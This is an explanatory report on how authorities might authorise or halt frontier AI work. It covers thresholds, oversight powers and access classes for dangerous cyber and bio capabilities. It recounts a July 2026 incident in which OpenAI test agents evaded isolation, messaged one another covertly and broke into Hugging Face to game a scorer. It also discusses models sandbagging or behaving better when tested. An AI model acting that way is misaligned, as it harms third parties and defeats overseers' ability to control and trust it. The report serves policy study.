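# Authorising and Halting the Development of Dangerous AI Capabilities

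## What is being authorised or halted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, so only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Proposals to authorise or halt this work would let a public authority forbid a company to build a particular model, allow the company to build it but not sell it, or order the company to stop work it has already begun.

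The reason for such a power is what the models might be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a 2023 white paper, lists designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control. It defines a frontier model as one that could have dangerous capabilities like these. A definition that leaves danger out is easier for an authority to use, because the authority usually has to find out whether a given model is dangerous.

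A capability is something a model can do when prompted well and given the right tools, whether or not it tends to do so. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that developers cannot reliably predict capabilities in advance, and that they keep discovering new ones in finished models through further training, new tools or better prompts. A single inspection therefore cannot establish everything a model can do.

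### From pretraining to open weights

Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field. A halt at this stage is easy to describe, because it means stopping the chips, but an authority would know least about the model then, since there is no finished version to test.

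After pretraining, developers turn the raw model into a useful one through post-training. They train it on chosen examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. Post-training usually takes far less computing than pretraining but can still add a lot of capability. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. A rule that applied only to the biggest pretraining runs would not cover post-training.

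Testing happens during development, as developers alternate between training and tests until the results satisfy them. When OpenAI tests for dangerous cybersecurity abilities, it switches off the filters that would normally block them so that it can measure the model's full abilities.

The company may then start using the model itself, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that a company may never release a model at all. Staff can use the model for legal or personnel work, or to help build the next model, which is the use that worries people most. Outsiders see very little of this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

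Limited access means giving a model to a few chosen outsiders. A model can evidently be at this stage and at public release at the same time. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It also released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes this in detail.

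In an ordinary public release, the company keeps the model on machines it controls, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. The company can tighten the filters, cut off a user or withdraw the model. It loses this control over other people's copies when it releases open weights, which means publishing the model's numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. An order to the developer then applies only to the developer's own copy.

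### A break-in during testing

An incident in July 2026 showed that controls applied only when a model is released to the public would miss a lot.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them in isolated virtual computers as agents, meaning models that use tools to work through a task step by step on their own. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to get round, so the effort did not help them.

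Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack. Two of the researchers work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. OpenAI's technical report, also from August 2026, dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

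The model behind most of this was an internal research prototype that OpenAI describes as "not intended for release". A gate requiring a decision before release would have been useless, because OpenAI never planned to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Its case is less clear, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the same week, but the copies in the test ran without the public version's safeguards.

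At the time, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6, under protest, because the US government had asked it to. The press reports that Perez cites run from 26 June, when news of the delay came out, to the model's release on 9 July. Also on 26 June, agents in an earlier run of the same test took administrator control of a server inside OpenAI. The government's request covered the sale of the model but not the testing.

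The decisions that mattered came earlier and were much smaller. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. These decisions closely fit the account in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

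One could argue that this was a security failure, which OpenAI should fix by building better sandboxes, without government involvement. The argument has some support: Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected. By November the company said it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But better sandboxes and closer monitoring affect how a company trains and tests its models, so relying on them means no longer treating release as the point of control. Whether anyone outside the company should have a say in its training and testing remains an open question.

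Existing law covers internal AI systems unevenly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, observed that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype at all. The EU's AI Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". Pistillo thinks this could include internal deployment, as did Charlotte Stix and colleagues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). But the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a system goes into service. A prototype still being tested seems more likely to fall under these exemptions than under the rule. California's Senate Bill 53 addresses internal use more explicitly, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from it.

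### Four things people call oversight

Someone who calls for oversight of AI may have any of four quite different powers in mind.

Notification is the weakest form of oversight. The developer tells an authority, for example, that it has begun a training run or that something has gone wrong, and the authority need not respond. Perez finds that American state laws on AI go little further, because they require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give nobody the power to interrupt a system.

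In an audit, an outsider examines the work and reports on it, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything non-public. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report, so the account of May and early June relies on the company's word. They also had no power to make OpenAI stop anything, whatever they found.

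Authorisation is permission that a developer must by law obtain before starting an activity. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to deploy frontier models, and possibly to develop them. The United States has so far taken the opposite approach. Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

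A stop order is a binding instruction to suspend or end a training run, a deployment or a particular capability. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and a restriction on some users became a halt to the deployment. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Perez reports that the government has never published the directive or stated its legal basis.

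Authorisation differs from the other three in what happens if the authority does nothing. Work that needs authorisation cannot go ahead, whereas work subject to notification, an audit or a possible stop order continues. The burden of proof also differs. A developer that needs permission has to show that its plan is safe enough, while an authority that wants to stop something has to find out about it first and then justify the order.

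The difference between a stop order and a permission requirement would have been large in July 2026. A stop order depends on somebody knowing there is something to stop, and OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. A permission requirement could have applied sooner, because OpenAI would have had to show that its sandboxes held before running the test. The drawback is that people learn a model is dangerous by testing it without safeguards, so an authority that took months to approve each test would know less about the dangers.

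### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A rule is binding if someone other than the company can enforce it, whereas the company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it wants. The two may be worded identically, and the voluntary commitment is sometimes stricter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities by threshold and requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This requirement applies earlier than most laws do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such company policies commonly include conditions for halting development. At OpenAI, however, an internal group only recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which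 responds to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI says that the older *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and it could drop those practices without breaking a law.

In the two American interventions of June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a model from the public because the US government wanted them to, and both objected. Anthropic was obeying an order, while OpenAI was honouring a request that, according to Perez, rested on voluntary agreements, and it could have refused. OpenAI also chose to quarantine the prototype's weights and delay training runs after the Hugging Face incident.

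Courts can impose conditions on development after harm has occurred. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over how it had tested its unreleased models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law and seeks monitoring, secure test environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), so a company's statements about its own safety can be used as evidence against it. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. If the state wins, a court could make testing conditions binding, but only on OpenAI and months after the harm.

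Any mechanism for controlling a dangerous capability, whether binding or voluntary, has to settle the same questions that OpenAI's on-call staff faced on 27 June as they responded to an alarm while a test was still running. It has to establish how dangerous the capability is, who may have it, who decides and on what evidence, under what conditions the work may continue, and what would stop it.

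## Sorting capabilities into levels

Companies use the results of tests like ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running in July 2026, to assign each model to a capability level. Models at the same level have similar abilities and must meet the same requirements, so an authority does not have to argue about each new model from scratch. Depending on the scheme, the requirements may apply before training, before internal use or only before release.

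The threshold is the measured value or finding at which a model moves up a level. It can be based on the amount of computing used to build the model, its behaviour in tests, or the harm people expect from it.

### Computing, ability or harm

A compute threshold sorts models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in a class with stricter duties. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The developer can work this out before training begins. It must then notify the European Commission, although it may argue that its model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also place a model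 below the threshold in the class.

Counting compute doesn't measure how efficiently the developer used it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of compute. If so, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold. A company can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers, or by building on open weights that someone else trained, unless the rule counts that earlier compute too.

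A capability threshold depends on tests of, for example, whether a model can complete a certain cyberattack or how much it helps a novice with laboratory work. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, notes that most risk management for AI has relied on tests like these because they are fairly simple to run. But a model's abilities are uneven, so it can fail every test and still be good at something dangerous that nobody thought to test. A score is also only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a company can keep it low without lying, by giving the model poor prompts, few tools or little time.

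A risk threshold is an estimated chance of a stated harm, such as a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. The estimate depends on who might attack and whether the safeguards would hold, which capability tests do not measure. Suppose ten groups would attempt such an attack in a year, the model adds one percentage point to each group's chance of success, and filters block nine of the ten groups. The model then raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by roughly one percentage point. If the filters block only five groups, the model raises it by about five points, even though its capabilities are the same.

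Caputo and colleagues regard numerical estimates as best practice, as in nuclear safety and aviation. They admit that some harms are hard to estimate this way, including loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. Estimates are also easy to manipulate. A developer that dislikes the result can assume fewer attackers or better filters, and an outsider would struggle to prove those assumptions wrong. Governments know more than companies do about malicious groups, which is one reason the memo proposes that governments supply some of the inputs.

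The memo recommends using numerical estimates where possible, representative scenarios of harm where they are not, and capability tests only where even scenarios fail. Before training, developers would forecast a model's tier from its planned compute, data and design. They would then test the model at intervals during training, after pretraining and again after post-training. The best use of a compute threshold seems to be identifying which training runs an authority should watch, since compute is too weak an indicator of what a finished model can do to determine its level.

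### How companies sort their own models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three subjects: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

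On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had described Astra as only near the threshold. OpenAI says it had since gathered more evidence and run more evaluations. The level a model is assigned therefore depends partly on how thoroughly it has been tested.

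On 5 November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical. It had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber only High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. If the figures are right, the Critical label is easy to believe. It is much harder to judge whether a model is Critical for self-improvement. One sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but OpenAI names no test that would settle whether it has built one.

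Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A CB-2 model could help attackers make novel weapons that might do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, but the difference between them depends on how much help counts and how novel the weapon would be, and Anthropic made that judgement about its own product.

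Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets them for areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. The company also uses early-warning tests, which are meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. An early alert makes sense if test scores tend to understate what a model can do.

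OpenAI's High level cannot be converted into a level at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Caputo and colleagues say these differences make it hard to work out how much risk society is accepting from all the companies together. Each company can also change its own thresholds. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, while Astra was approaching the top level. It later classified Astra as Critical, so there is no sign that it moved the threshold to avoid doing so, though it could have.

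### Two schemes for public levels

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) offers a scheme that a legislature could adopt. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree:

- autonomy, meaning that it can carry out many steps or complex actions without much human oversight;
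- generality, meaning that it has a wide scope and can do tasks for which nobody specifically trained it;
- intelligence, meaning that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A system with none of the three goes into Risk Tier 0, and a system with all three goes into Tier 3. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in Tier 1 because it excels at a single task. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1, because it was general but not very competent. OpenAI's o3, both general and competent, is in Tier 2. Tier 4 depends only on computing and covers any system that takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run. The institute would prohibit such systems until countries agreed to lift the cap.

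Counting properties ignores what a system is good at. A program that designed pathogens as well as AlphaFold predicts protein structures would be in Tier 1 alongside GPT-3. The top tier has the opposite problem of being too strict. The agents in OpenAI's July test arguably had all three properties, which would put them in Tier 3, where a system needs a mathematical proof that people can control it before anyone may deploy it. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large neural network. The institute hopes that AI will soon write software that people can verify in this way, but until then its Tier 3 would effectively ban deployment.

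Caputo and colleagues would instead sort systems by expected harm. They suggest tiers such as acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable, without settling on how many there should be. In their example, an 85% chance of fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. Safeguards can move a system down a tier. A regulator could prescribe particular safeguards whatever they cost, or let companies choose any mix that reduces the risk enough, which would reward cheaper and better safeguards. If attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable system may stay in the unacceptable tier.

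The memo leaves the lines between levels to public deliberation and governments, because where they belong depends on how much danger people will accept. This is reasonable, but an authority could not apply the memo's scheme immediately, whereas it could apply most of the institute's.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of threshold in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a model to predict an enormous body of data. He wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict, and to base shared safety standards partly on that comparison.

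Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a text that the model did not see in training, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. Over *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower is better.

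The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published for its main evaluation set. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

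This uncertainty is his main reason for wanting limits. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits and milestones would follow. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so such a limit could stop a run before the model was finished. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

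The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not name the first limit or say when it might take effect. The proposal also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

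Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief makes the same point in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. No text is perfectly predictable, so the score must have a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, small improvements in the score would mean larger jumps in ability, and an error of 0.02 in the limit could matter a great deal.

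The most serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those releases came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now.

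In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that about 52% of progress would continue under a limit (margin of error 35% to 75%), so a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit pushed those companies to put all their effort into post-training. That shift would probably make the limit less effective than his estimate suggests.

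Companies could also cheat. They usually want their models to score well on benchmarks, but under a limit they would want worse scores. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite however capable it is. An inspector would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones.

### What a score leaves open

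A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on the test setup. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. If a law had set a threshold at 80%, whether Astra crossed it would have depended on the harness.

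The standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies, but an authority deciding on a level should use the higher score. Otherwise a model could stay in a low level only because the standard harness was poor. The rule would also have to say how much effort testers must put into raising a model's score, since they could always try another tool.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and either behave better than usual or sandbag (deliberately do badly). According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, and current methods of auditing their behaviour to work less well. Low scores would then be least trustworthy for the most capable models, where mistakes matter most. Perplexity is probably harder to fake, because it is calculated from a model's raw predictions rather than from how it behaves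 in a task.

Capability is different from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. ExploitGym was not designed to measure whether OpenAI's agents would attack a company outside the test, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to do so. For misuse by people, capability is usually enough to set the level, since the user supplies the intention. For a model acting on its own, propensity matters as well. Even then, an authority should be slow to treat good behaviour as a reason to lower a model's level. Further training can change how the model behaves, and it may behave well in a test because it is being tested.

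Finally, a level can go out of date without any change to the model, because an old model gets new tools or somebody discovers a jailbreak, a way of getting past its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping older models that used similar amounts of compute and data, and retesting one from each group when a new technique appears. They are not certain that similar models would respond alike, but retesting every old model for every new tool would be impractical.

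### Which mistakes to prefer

Suppose an authority has to classify 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Below the line | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The test flags 28 models, but only 9 of them, about a third, are dangerous. Although the test is right nine times out of ten, harmless models so outnumber dangerous ones that most of the flags are false alarms. The test also misses one dangerous model, which remains among the 172 it did not flag.

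The authority could run a second test of the same quality and flag only the models that fail both. If the tests make their mistakes independently, it would flag about 10 models, 8 of them dangerous, and miss about 2 dangerous ones. If it instead flagged every model that fails either test, it would miss only 0.1 dangerous models on average but wrongly flag about 36 harmless ones. Compared with a single test, this rule catches 0.9 more dangerous models and wrongly flags 17.1 more harmless ones, or 19 false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. It is better than a single test only if missing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as holding back a harmless one.

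For the worst harms, a public body should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, at least when a flag leads to closer testing or better security. A false alarm may then delay a model's release by a few months, which is far less serious than a mass poisoning or the release of dangerous open weights, neither of which can be undone. The argument is weaker when a flag leads to a ban, because holding back a useful model can also lead to deaths or leave software unprotected. OpenAI says that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious Firefox flaws, which Mozilla has begun to fix. And if two flags in three are wrong, companies will have good reason to complain and officials may stop taking the flags seriously.

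Caputo and colleagues would build the preference into the line with a safety buffer. If the line is at 60 and the test can be wrong by 5 points, every model that scores 55 or more goes into the higher tier. The buffer shrinks as the test improves and is larger for more dangerous tiers. The second test could then be used to move models out of the higher tier after the first has put them there.

### Reopening a classification

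Classifications soon become wrong unless they can be revised. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that seems to belong in the stricter class. A developer whose model the Commission has put in that class can ask for a reassessment, but only once six months have passed since the decision.

Raising a capability's level should be easier than lowering it. Anyone with evidence should be able to ask for a higher level, including outside researchers, customers and the company's own staff, because any of them might find a new jailbreak. The authority would have to screen these requests, or competitors might use them to delay one another. Lowering a level should require new tests, run with the best available tools by somebody other than the developer. Caputo and colleagues similarly ask for a heavier burden of proof before anyone shrinks a safety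 buffer at the higher tiers. During a review, the higher of the current and proposed levels should apply.

Under the company frameworks, outsiders can publish evidence, but each company decides whether to consider it. OpenAI could lower Astra's classification to High without the agreement of any outside body.

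## Deciding who may use a capability

A capability level describes a model and stays the same whoever uses it, so rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical does not settle who may use it. An access class does this by defining which people or organisations may use a capability and what conditions they must meet. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang could send Astra the same request, and only an access class would distinguish between them.

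An authority needs classes because, with levels alone, it would have to allow a capability to everybody or to nobody. That is a poor choice when attackers and the people repairing software use the same skill to find flaws. It also needs levels, because otherwise it would end up vetting people who want to use harmless models.

### A ladder of access

The classes below run from the smallest group to the largest.

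| Access class | What its members can use | What to check first | Can access be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Unfinished models, with filters off | Their role and their need for the model | Yes |
| Government testers | Models and safeguards before release | The agency's agreement with the developer, and its staff | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
| Vetted defenders | A finished model with some filters lifted | The organisation, its security, and its right to test the systems involved | Yes |
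| Identified customers | A finished model with a few filters relaxed | Identity, account security and stated work | Yes |
| General public | A finished model with all its filters | An account, then each request | Yes, though a banned user may open another account |
| Anyone, through open weights | A copy they can alter | Nothing that binds later holders | No |

For the first four classes, somebody checks the person or the organisation. A company knows almost nothing about most members of the public, so it has to judge their requests instead, using software. If it releases a model's weights openly, it can't check the users or judge their requests.

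Withdrawing access affects only future use. A defender who has already used a model to write a working exploit still has the exploit after losing the account. It therefore makes sense to check people more carefully before granting access if the capability produces something they can keep.

### How Anthropic divided one model

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to let defenders use the model first. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

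In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also admitted.

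A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity filters, and Fable 5 to the public. The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. They catch questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they catch, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and the two cost the same.

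Sending a request to a weaker model does less damage than refusing it, because someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer. Anthropic could therefore use very broad filters. It diverted most biology and chemistry requests because it had concluded that its older filter, aimed at a narrow set of bioweapons questions, might no longer be enough. Much of the burden fell on medical researchers. Anthropic planned a separate class of access for a few of them, with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters still on. A person can thus have special access to one capability but only the general public's access to another.

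In Anthropic's own tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters. Participants in an outside bug bounty did try, and found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of work. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to look for misuse across many requests.

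Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. Better filters changed who could use the capability, which itself stayed roughly the same.

Since 6 October Anthropic has sorted cybersecurity users into three classes, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Specialized Access is for testing things like power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Glasswing's members move into this class.

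### OpenAI's restriction on Astra

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two classes above the general public. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that do penetration testing or develop exploits. OpenAI gives the public and Blue members the same version of Astra, with standard safeguards. Only Red members get a version that refuses less. With GPT-6 Sol, another of its general models, Blue members get fewer refusals too. A Blue member may therefore have to use Sol for a sensitive defensive task that requires Red membership on Astra. Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI also rates Critical.

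Blue access is much closer to public access than to Red access. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test in which the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of high-risk requests, such as how to bypass a login. The Blue version answered about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older specialised model, answered 57.3%. Blue members evidently get almost no help with such requests, though they get more than the public does with milder ones.

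OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about giving individuals access. An independent researcher can apply to use Anthropic's Mythos models under Defense Access, but cannot apply to use the less restricted version of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI says it is working on extending that version to Blue.

### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Both companies wrote their own classes and can rewrite them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that public bodies such as national AI safety institutes should run a common scheme with three tiers:

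- Tier 1, AI for Learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously or download.
- Tier 2, AI for Exploration, is for research and development, and users register and prove their identity as capability rises.
- Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is open only to vetted organisations, which use the model under a recorded agreement and cannot download it.

The scheme first assigns a tier to the system. It scores the system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of errors in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest score decides:

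*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A tutoring program might score 1 for its declared use but 3 for autonomy, because it could act on outside systems by itself for long periods. It would still go into Tier 3, so a company can't get a dangerous model into a low tier by calling it educational.

Users then qualify for a tier by meeting its conditions. For Tier 3, these are legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards, weighed against the consequences of misuse. Toh and Jain don't say what would prove a legitimate need or what a rejected applicant could do. This is a large gap in a scheme about access. An official deciding on an application would find Anthropic's list of acceptable certificates and test reports much more useful.

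The scheme also doesn't fit Anthropic's split well. The model behind Fable 5 was at the frontier, so it belongs in Tier 3, which would bar the public from using it. A regulator could treat Fable 5 and its filters as a separate, less capable system, but then the tier would depend on the filters working.

The three-tier model is a proposal that nobody has tried. Its main evidence comes from other people's experiments on open weights. In one, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. This evidence is a good reason to keep a dangerous model's weights private, but it doesn't show that three tiers are the right number or that vetting would keep out people who mean harm.

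### Four hard cases

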